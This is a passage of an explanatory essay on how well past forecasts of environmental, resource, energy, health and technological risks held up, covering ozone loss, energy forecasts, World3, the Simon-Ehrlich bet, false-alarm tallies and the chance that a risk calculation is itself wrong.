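The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the latest official estimate of ozone loss was 7.5% and nobody had measured any. Negotiators signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the Halley results appeared, though it committed them only to further research and talks. They agreed to limit CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, while the aircraft were collecting evidence over Antarctica.

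Molina and Rowland's point about how long CFCs last supported early action whichever estimate of ozone loss was right. Only about a tenth of the lower atmosphere passes through the upper stratosphere every five years, so one common CFC lasts for about 50 years. If governments waited for clear damage before stopping emissions, the damage would continue for decades afterward. But this argument could not show how much money the precaution was worth. Rowland recalled that as the estimates fell in the early 1980s, the industry used them to justify continued production.

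Governments later strengthened the treaty and banned production of the most damaging compounds in rich countries from 1996. Without these agreements, the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would have tripled by about 2050, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Scientists now expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s. Because of the restrictions, nobody can check which estimate of the eventual loss was closest.

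## Why did forecasts of resource shortage and energy demand fail?

Forecasts of famine, exhausted mines and soaring energy demand mostly failed because forecasters assumed that people would not change their behavior when food, metals or fuel became scarce. They made this mistake in both verbal arguments and quantitative models. Farmers, engineers and drivers respond to shortages and rising prices, whereas chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way regardless of predictions. Forecasters who expected people to adapt did better, though some of their success was luck.

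### American energy use in 2000

Many energy forecasts made in the 1970s ended in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares them with the outcome. US energy use in 2000 was about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), at the very bottom of the range of the dozens of forecasts that the US Department of Energy had reviewed in 1979. The table gives some of the forecasts discussed in the paper.

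| Forecast | Method | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends, engineering and judgement | 141 | +37% |
| US Interior Department, 1972 | Trend | 201 | +95% |
| The same, revised in 1975 | Trend, adjusted for higher prices and new policies | 172 | +67% |
| Amory Lovins, 1976 | Scenario based on efficiency | Close to 103 | Near zero |
| Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson, 1979 | Economic model | 168 | +63% |

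The Interior Department assumed in 1972 that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, in step with the economy, as it had for two decades. Then the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 pushed up prices, and Americans began to use energy more efficiently. Their economy still grew about 2.3-fold between 1973 and 2000. If energy use, about 80 exajoules in 1973, had kept pace, it would have reached about 185. Slower economic growth therefore explains only about 16 of the 98 exajoules by which the forecast was too high. The rest came from a fall in the energy used per dollar of output. (Part of that fall reflects a shift towards services and imported goods, not better machines.)

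Hudson and Jorgenson's error is stronger evidence against models, because they made their forecast after the first oil shock and assumed roughly the right energy prices for 2000. Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner later found that models like theirs reproduce actual energy consumption only if prices are set several times higher than they really were. They attributed this to the models' inability to represent how technology improves in response to events.

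More complex models did not help either. In the early 1980s Will Keepin, a visitor at a research institute in Austria, almost exactly reproduced the results of its multimillion-dollar energy study using a hand calculator and some of the study's main assumptions. The computer model had added little to the modellers' opinions, which fits Ascher's finding that accuracy depends mostly on core assumptions.

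In *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, the physicist Amory Lovins started from the different assumption that people want warm rooms, light and transport rather than energy itself, and argued that much less fuel could provide them. His "soft path" combined efficiency with renewable energy. The total energy use his graph showed for 2000 was almost exactly right.

Craig and colleagues call Lovins's graph impressionistic, but he had drawn on many engineering and economic calculations about possible savings, so this was not simply a verbal argument proving more accurate than the models. He was also arguing that a low-energy future was feasible, which is a weaker claim than predicting one.

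He was partly lucky, too. His graph showed energy use falling at the end of the century, but actual use rose by 1.7% a year in the 1990s, so the two curves met near the date used to check the forecast. He projected that renewables would supply 26% of energy and nuclear power none, but renewables supplied 7% and the country had about 100 working reactors. Anyone who picks the best of many forecasts after the event is likely to pick a lucky one.

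Luck probably doesn't fully explain Lovins's success, because others who studied how households used energy also forecast well. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Few families would buy a second system, so the commission correctly expected electricity demand to grow more slowly. The commission used detailed models and Lovins mostly made rough sketches, but both considered what people needed energy for, and that better assumption seems to have mattered more than the method.

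Energy experts of the time were little help in choosing between the forecasts. When Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 of them to grade major energy studies, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who worried more about the environment gave it an A−.

Verbal reasoning helped the oil company Shell prepare for a crisis without predicting when it would come. Before 1973 its planners wrote stories about possible futures, and the most important danger they identified was the growing market power of a few oil-producing countries. The exercise helped the company respond faster when the crisis came.

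### Famine and the price of metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade killed a few million people, roughly a hundredth of his forecast. Since 1968, the world's population has grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and food per person has risen by about a quarter.

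Ehrlich was right that the population was growing very fast, at about 2% a year, but wrong about how much food farmers could grow. Plant breeders had already developed wheat and rice with much higher yields, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Earlier warnings of famine had encouraged this research, and so helped prevent the famine they predicted. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast, because Indian farmers were planting the new wheat before his book came out, and he had said that no such effort could prevent the famine.

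The economist Julian Simon argued that shortages tend to be temporary because they raise prices, which leads people to find new deposits, use less or switch to something else. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that metals would become cheaper. Ehrlich, with two colleagues, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the difference between the metals' total price in 1980 and their total price in September 1990, adjusted for inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid $576.07. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi.

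Simon's argument explains only some of these price falls. A new extraction method made copper cheaper, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*. But the price of tin fell largely because an international cartel that had propped it up ran out of money in 1985.

The winner also depended on the decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99. The real bet covered one of his 15 worst periods, and his best was 1998 to 2008. This is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it sounds, because the periods overlap and span only about 11 separate decades, and the data stop near the top of a commodity boom. An earlier study split the 20th century into ten decades and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, as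 well as a bet on the whole century.

Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that only two of the wager's five metals, copper and chromium, cost more in 2024 than in 1980, after inflation. According to Econlib, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie found that the five prices were not much different in 2022 than in 1900. If prices have no strong trend, either side of a ten-year bet has a roughly even chance of winning. The flat trend is better evidence against Ehrlich than the bet, because the population grew about fivefold over the same period without these metals becoming much more expensive. But the trend also gives little support to Simon's belief that they would keep getting cheaper.

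According to a column by Donella Meadows, Ehrlich said the bet "doesn't mean anything" and that he still expected the prices to rise "eventually". That forecast has no date, like Perrow's "at some time".

### How World3 collapses

Meadows was herself the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the most famous attempt to model scarcity. A team at MIT wrote it for the Club of Rome, an informal group concerned with global problems, using a computer model called World3. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) compares the model to a system of tanks, pipes and valves. The tanks hold people, farmland, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution, and the program repeatedly updates each one:

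new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

The levels also control the flows, which creates feedback. Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, who start families of their own 15–30 years later, and more factories produce more goods to invest in further factories. The "standard run" assumes no major change in how society works, and it ends in collapse:

1. Population and industry grow exponentially and use up resources, which the model cannot replace.
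2. As the best mines run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extraction, and eventually it cannot replace its worn-out factories.
3. Industrial output falls early in the 21st century. Farming falls too, because it depends on fertiliser and machinery.
4. The population keeps growing for a while, then shrinks as people run short of food and health care.

Doubling the resources delays the collapse surprisingly little. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate r, it lasts for:

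ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r years

The MIT team assumed that resources would last 250 years at a constant rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts 60 years, and twice the supply lasts only 76. When the team doubled the resources in its World3 model, industry grew so large that pollution caused the collapse instead of resource shortage.

The arithmetic is right, but the growth rate matters more than the size of the stock. If use grows by only 1% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 125 years.

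In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex argued that World3's assumptions of a fixed stock of usable resources and diminishing returns from better extraction technology did not fit history. Craig and colleagues report that World3 no longer tended to collapse when modellers allowed for innovation and substitution.

The MIT team included technological progress in its model, but it treated some improvements as a single step. In one run, recycling and similar measures cut the need for fresh resources to a quarter of its earlier level from 1975. If industry grows by 4% a year, resource use returns to its earlier level after about 35 years. Using resources 4% more efficiently every year would instead offset the growth for as long as engineers could keep making such improvements. The real disagreement was about how long they could do so, and past data could not settle it.

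The title of a 1973 paper by the economist William Nordhaus described an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester as "measurement without data". The team had based World3 on Forrester's model, and Bardi, who defends World3, says that the attack clearly extended to *The Limits to Growth*. World3 has more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, and its builders did no statistical analysis of the errors in them. For the effect of pollution on life expectancy, for example, they drew several curves and chose the one they thought most accurate. They replied that the feedback loops mattered much more than the exact numbers. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of wrong input values, but not against the Sussex group's charge of structural error.

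The 1992 update did little to answer these objections. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, found that it used almost the same model. In its baseline run, food per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Food per person has instead risen by more than a tenth since then. The modellers always said that their runs were not exact predictions, but the baseline was supposed to show what would happen without a major change of policy, and the world has not adopted the limits on growth that they recommended.

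### Does World3 fit the data?

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from a later version of World3 with real data. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The standard run, which had fitted best in earlier comparisons, did not fit as well as these two.

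*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), Herrington's thesis on the same question, says that the data were close to all four scenarios and calls this a testament to the model's accuracy. But one of the four is a stable world with no collapse, so a close fit to all of them provides almost no evidence about whether collapse is coming. For several variables, the scenarios separate significantly only after 2020, and the thesis warns that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking of the scenarios. Extending past trends in a straight line might have predicted the data up to 2020 about as well as the model did.

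Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, selecting 35 of the model's inputs for possible adjustment to match eight sets of data. The average error fell by 18%, and the adjusted model predicted collapse between 2024 and 2030. With so many adjustable inputs, a better fit to past data is unsurprising. But the fit was worse than in the standard run for food and resources, which are central to the predicted collapse. One adjusted input has 102% of working-age people in the labour force. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the predicted timing.

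The collapse has not happened so far. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026), a sympathetic check of the adjusted model, acknowledges that the model implied a significant slump by 2025 and that none occurred. World manufacturing output and the cereal harvest both grew that year. Nebel and colleagues had seen a possible turning point in the UN's Human Development Index, which fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the index had recovered to a record high by 2023.

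Warm responded by raising the initial stock of resources from 1.3 trillion tonnes to 1.55 trillion, which moves the industrial peak to about now. A larger stock may be justified, but if supporters enlarge it whenever a predicted date passes, no delay can count against the model. The 2024–2030 period is not over, and the two scenarios that Herrington found closest to the data put the decline later, so the data to 2026 do not rule them out.

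### The missing response

Each of these failed forecasts assumed that some human response would stay fixed. The Interior Department assumed a constant link between energy and economic growth, Ehrlich expected farmers to fall behind whatever anyone did, and World3 still keeps the relationships between its variables constant. World3 did have one advantage over Ehrlich's argument, because its assumptions were explicit and the Sussex group could identify exactly which ones produced the collapse.

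A forecaster who expects people to respond may still not know how fast they will. Simon's argument included no estimate of how fast substitutes would appear, and Lovins greatly overestimated how quickly Americans would adopt renewable energy.

People also respond less reliably when what they are using up has no price. Nordhaus thought that markets and new technology could deal with scarce resources but might not prevent environmental damage, because polluters often do not pay for it and governments may fail to make them. He wrote that the false alarms about resources did not prove "that the woods are safe". No market charged anyone for destroying ozone, so limiting CFCs took a treaty.

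## How often are verbal warnings false alarms, and verbal reassurances wrong?

Researchers who have tried to count false alarms have reported rates from about 5% to about 40%. The rates differ mostly because the researchers chose their cases differently and disagreed about which side had to prove its point. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of mistaken reassurances. For those we have only a short list of notorious failures, such as the reassurances about mad cow disease. Like Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine, these cases show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are.

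### Four false alarms out of 88

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 warnings that somebody had called false alarms, and agreed in only four cases. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later explained the two tests that a case had to pass:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and acted on it, for example with a ban or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count.
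2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. On the scale they used, high confidence means 67–95%.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
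| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which also prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms were about a technology. American regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, but it does not seem to affect people the same way. They also stopped approving food irradiation for many years, although irradiated food proved safe to eat. The other two were about natural diseases, a corn blight and the swine flu of 1976.

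The swine flu warning shows how a plausible verbal argument can fail. A strain resembling the deadly flu of 1918 had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. Experts thought that epidemics came about every 11 years, that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. All three ideas suggested that an epidemic was coming. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients.

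Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, or about 5%. The share of all warnings that were false could be quite different, because their list left out warnings that nobody disputed or that had been forgotten. Nearly a third of the cases appeared in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a report from ACSH, an American advocacy group that is sceptical of such scares.

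The result also depends on the burden of proof, because the second test requires good evidence that something is harmless, which is hard to get. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Counting all 32 uncertain cases as false alarms would raise the share from 5% to 41%. But that would err in the other direction, because the 32 include mad cow disease, which did kill people.

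If the uncertain cases are excluded, 4 of the remaining 32 cases, or about 13%, were false alarms. Adding the 11 unregulated cases as false alarms raises this to 15 of 43, or 35%. That figure is too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Some of the verdicts are too generous to the warnings. Hansen and Tickner argue that critics of the fear of nuclear accidents had overlooked radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. But high costs can't make a warning about accidents correct. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the 2007 paper, that its criteria classified many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, Cox said the researchers treated ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Cox thought this might explain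 why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but still think genuine false alarms are rare.

### Ignored warnings and exaggerated ones

The European Environment Agency compiled the opposite kind of list in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), and published a second volume in 2013. Every case study in the first volume covers a real hazard that authorities failed to act on despite early warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. The volume shows that ignoring a warning can do great harm, but it includes only warnings that came true, so it cannot show how many other warnings were false alarms.

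Asbestos is the best-known case. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. She did not estimate how many people it would kill. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that it caused lung cancer in heavily exposed workers. Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999, and about 5,000 people a year still die there from past exposure. *Late Lessons* cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

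Asbestos also led to a later scare that was probably exaggerated. After Congress passed a law in 1986 on asbestos in schools, many American school districts removed it, at a cost of several billion dollars a year. Nelson (1996), in *An Endless Series of Hobgoblins*, argues that removal often left more fibres in the air and would probably kill more removal workers than the people it saved. Nelson was a fellow of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless count asbestos in schools as a real risk. Deane's mechanism applies to both factories and schools, but the danger depends on how much dust people breathe, which she said little about. Comparing a dusty factory with an intact school wall requires measuring the dust and estimating the harm.

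The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hansen and Tickner. A New York Times reviewer summarised Wildavsky (1997), *But Is It True?*, as finding claims of imminent catastrophe, apart from ozone depletion, "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". That phrase groups unproven claims with false ones, whereas Hansen and Tickner call a warning false only if it has been proven false. Wildavsky was also too sceptical about global warming, which has since continued much as climate models projected.

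The two sides sometimes agree about the facts and disagree only about whether to call a warning a false alarm. According to The New Republic's *Balance in the Earth*, Wildavsky found no evidence that acid rain was a significant danger in the United States except in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests. Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk because it harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. A warning that acid rain was damaging some forests would have been right, but not a warning that it was destroying forests across the country.

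The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample, taken from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology, which came out before scientists had settled many of them. Mazur reassessed 31 of its warnings, made between 1948 and 1971, and judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his book of the same name. With only 31 cases, the margin of error on the false-alarm rate runs from about 26% to 59%, and Lawless picked warnings that had already become controversial. Mazur also had to settle some disputed questions himself. For example, he says research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, while Hansen and Tickner count electromagnetic fields as undecided.

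Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings made during a run of other health scares were less likely to be true, but heavy publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was true even though she wrote as a journalist and citizen and published soon after two other scares.

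### Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method physicists were using, which was to fire protons at atoms. Nuclei repel protons, so nearly all of them missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

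The physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by a report of the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which a colleague of Rutherford's had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If one neutron could split an atom and release two more, the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard did not know which element would do this, but physicists found in 1939 that uranium could. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

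A chain reaction can change completely when conditions change only slightly. Suppose each split atom causes k further splits on average. After n rounds, the number of splits per round has been multiplied by:

kⁿ

A reaction that starts with 1,000 splits has almost certainly died out after 100 rounds if k is 0.9, but has about 14 million splits in the hundredth round if k is 1.1. Physicists who ran only experiments in which k stays below 1 would see the reaction die out every time, however many they ran.

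*Scientific American* made this mistake in its 1940 article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". The article described a French experiment in which a chain reaction in uranium died out because the neutrons moved too fast. The French team cautioned that the result might hold only under their conditions, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general. Sandberg points out in *Don't Worry* that engineers could change the conditions. They could slow the neutrons down, as in a reactor, or use material that fast neutrons split easily, as in a bomb.

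Sandberg argues that a reassurance like this is sound only if nobody can change the conditions, if the result extends smoothly to new ones, or if the danger requires the thing said to be impossible. Monsanto's argument that weeds would not become resistant to glyphosate failed because farmers began spraying much more of it. Sandberg makes the same objection to the claim that AI is safe because it will always make things up, since people also make things up and can still be dangerous.

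Some reassurances do cover the new conditions. In 2008, physicists at the European laboratory CERN said that their new particle collider would not create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, because cosmic rays had been hitting the planet with more energy for billions of years. In 1946, three physicists at Los Alamos reported that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that at any temperature, hot air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. A calculation like this can leave out a reaction. In 1954, American designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, which turned out to be about two and a half times as powerful as expected.

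### What can a few famous mistakes prove?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2017 essay, use Rutherford's mistake to argue against putting much trust in confident dismissals of a future technology. They also cite Enrico Fermi, who called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and built the first reactor three years later, and Wilbur Wright, who recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. He and his brother flew two years later.

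The researcher Michael Aird largely agreed with their conclusion but thought these examples were weak evidence for it:

- **Rutherford** provoked the discovery that proved him wrong, so the timing was not a coincidence. He may also have been hiding his real opinion, since he had privately advised a British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.
- **Fermi** explained that by "remote possibility" he meant about 10%. One event with a 10% chance does not show that a forecaster is bad.
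- **Wright** was remembering a private remark seven years later, and may have been exaggerating or just discouraged when he made it.

Aird also pointed out that people looking for bad forecasts would find a few even if experts were nearly always right. If experts had confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies and been right 99% of the time, there would still be ten failures to quote.

One reader replied to Aird that Rutherford's role in the discovery made technology look less predictable, because he could not have foreseen that his speech would inspire it. Another thought it hardly mattered that Fermi meant 10%, because anyone who heard "remote possibility" would have been misled anyway. The second reply is a good objection to relying on verbal reassurances, but not to Fermi's judgement.

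The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked examples are useful if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only about 100 really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did. This minimum is useful, but it depends on who draws up the list of 100. It also measures only how often people were surprised. Calculating how often reassurances were wrong would require counting the dismissals that proved right.

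### Has any prediction of apocalypse come true?

Sceptics of AI risk sometimes argue from the record of earlier predictions of doom. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, similarly calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

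No past warning of human extinction has come true, but we would observe this whether the warnings were foolish or sensible, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence against such warnings. In an example from John Leslie, a man who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risks were low.

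Even if we accept Leslie's reasoning, the evidence is limited. If there had been 20 independent warnings of extinction, the chance that none came true would be 12% if each had a 10% chance of being right, and 82% if each had a 1% chance. That outcome is about seven times as likely at the lower figure, but it could not distinguish a 1% risk from a risk of zero. There have also been far fewer than 20 serious warnings that a technology might cause extinction. Some Victorian doctors feared that rail travel caused madness, and New Yorkers feared electric wires after one killed a repairman in 1889. Neither fear was about extinction, though the investor Sarah Guo said in 2024 that people had once considered "everything from trains to electricity" the end of the world.

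The record is more informative about lesser disasters, because they leave survivors who can check the forecast. Most of Lewis's examples are of this kind. He is right that the predicted age of famine was a false alarm. But he also counts as a false alarm a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, on the grounds that COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis suggests. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to humanity's existence even though it has not happened. If he is right, a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster never comes.

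Wildavsky argued in an Econlib article that societies should often wait until harm occurs, then learn and recover from it, because preventing it requires knowing what will happen, when, and how to stop it. Waiting can work for a food additive, which is likely to make some people ill before it harms everyone, but not for extinction.

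## What makes each kind of forecast fail?

Quantitative models usually fail because the modeller left out a cause or treated a changing relationship as fixed. More accurate inputs cannot correct either mistake. Verbal arguments can reveal a missing cause, but they often fail because they are compatible with almost any outcome. Someone can describe a real danger correctly without indicating how often it will do harm or how people will respond.

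### Four conditions for trusting a model

Two researchers at RAND, James Hodges and James Dewar, worked out what a situation must be like before anyone can have high confidence in a model of it. Craig and colleagues list their conditions:

1. People can observe the situation.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure also stays constant when conditions outside the model vary.
4. People can collect ample and accurate data about it.

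Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, so engineers can predict the orbits precisely enough for navigation. Craig and colleagues judged that long-range energy forecasts don't meet either of the constancy conditions, because people keep inventing things and changing their habits. The table adds rougher judgments about seven other forecasts, and a specialist could dispute some of them.

| Forecast | Observable? | Constant over time? | Constant in unmodelled conditions? | Ample data? | Outcome |
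|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a computer worm | Yes | Yes | No (congestion) | Yes | Right about the speed until networks clogged |
| Average global temperature | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 14 of 17 projections consistent, after allowing for emissions |
| Costs of energy technologies | Yes | Mostly | No (new policies) | Yes | Closer than experts, but usually too high |
| Deaths from vCJD, as of 2003 | Yes | Probably | Mostly | More each year | Ranges contained the result |
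| Loss of ozone | Yes | Yes | No (cloud particles) | For reactions between gases | Right at 40 km, but missed the ozone hole |
| Reactor core melts | Yes | No (plants improved) | No (shared causes) | For pumps, not for melts | Right kind of accident, rate probably too low |
| American energy use in 2000 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Up to 95% too high |
| Nuclear winter | No | Yes | Unknown | No | Untested |

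The four conditions' verdicts match the outcomes only loosely. The worm model ignored congestion and the cost formulas ignored new policies, but both did fairly well because these omissions had moderate effects. The ozone models left out a few reactions that turned out to cause most of the ozone loss over Antarctica. The size of an omission's effect matters, but the four conditions don't help estimate it.

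These four criteria are also much easier to apply in hindsight. In 1984 a chemist could have said in good faith that the ozone models met all four, because nobody had yet shown that cloud particles mattered. Anyone can check in advance whether a system is observable and whether data exist, but running a model doesn't reveal whether something missing from it would change the result. Somebody has to think of the missing factor and make a verbal argument for why it might matter.

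Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, argued that models nobody can validate still have legitimate uses. Craig and colleagues' list of uses for energy models includes exposing gaps in the data and teaching managers how a complicated system behaves, but not accurate prediction.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

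P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only the chance of disaster (X) if its own argument is sound (A), written P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the chance of disaster is one in 100. The two parts are:

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
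- argument unsound: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a refined calculation that cut the reported risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total. An independent check that made a mistake less likely would lower it much more. The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. If the reported risk had been 10%, the same two inputs would leave the total at almost exactly 10%.

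Some published risk estimates are far below one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk about particle colliders, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

There is some evidence for the one in 1,000, though one can object that both it and the one in 100 are guesses. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading journals. They also estimate from hospital studies that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. Neither figure comes from risk assessments, and many mistakes would not change a report's conclusion. Still, anyone who claims an error rate far below one in 1,000 needs to explain why.

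The one-in-100 figure is much harder to defend, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. A flaw in a safety argument does not mean the danger is real. Physicists had estimated that a collider at Brookhaven, New York, had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, although anyone alive to look would see that they had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake and found that the chance was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

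If the chance of disaster given an unsound safety argument were only one in a million, the total in the example would fall to two in a billion. The right value for that chance depends on whether the disaster has a plausible mechanism once we set the safety argument aside. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, but releasing a new virus might have a plausible way of killing millions. Judging this takes a verbal argument, which the formula cannot be used to check.

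In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replies that probabilities for risk management often have to come from experts' qualitative assessments, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. That is a good reason to use a rough number, but not to trust it. The formula is most useful for showing that a report has not justified its estimate of one in a billion, and it does not establish that the true risk is one in 100,000.

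Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) tried to measure how much risk is missing from models. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, they compared the early risks of rockets, reactors and other systems with the share of those risks that analysts understood at the time. Unknown or underrated causes commonly added four or five times the known risk. If that ratio held for an estimate of one in a billion, the true risk would be five or six in a billion, far below one in 100,000.

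But none of the systems they studied was anywhere near that safe. The ratio probably grows as the calculated risk shrinks, because extra backups lower the calculated risk without removing shared causes of failure. The Boeing 787's batteries vented smoke nearly 400 times as often as calculated, but that is one notorious case, so it shows only that the ratio can be very large.

### Two weapons calculations

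In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Hans Bethe's estimates, made before the first test in July 1945, indicated that the bomb would not create the conditions for this. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses.

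A famous probability for this disaster came from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, in which Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated risk was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure.

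Teller and two colleagues found in their full analysis, the 1946 Los Alamos National Laboratory report, that hot air would always lose energy too fast to keep burning, but they gave no probability. Where they lacked a measurement, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. They still called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

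The analysis of whether a nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire was right, though incomplete. Wiescher and Langanke note that it left out a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests later doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere, but the reaction did not set the air on fire.

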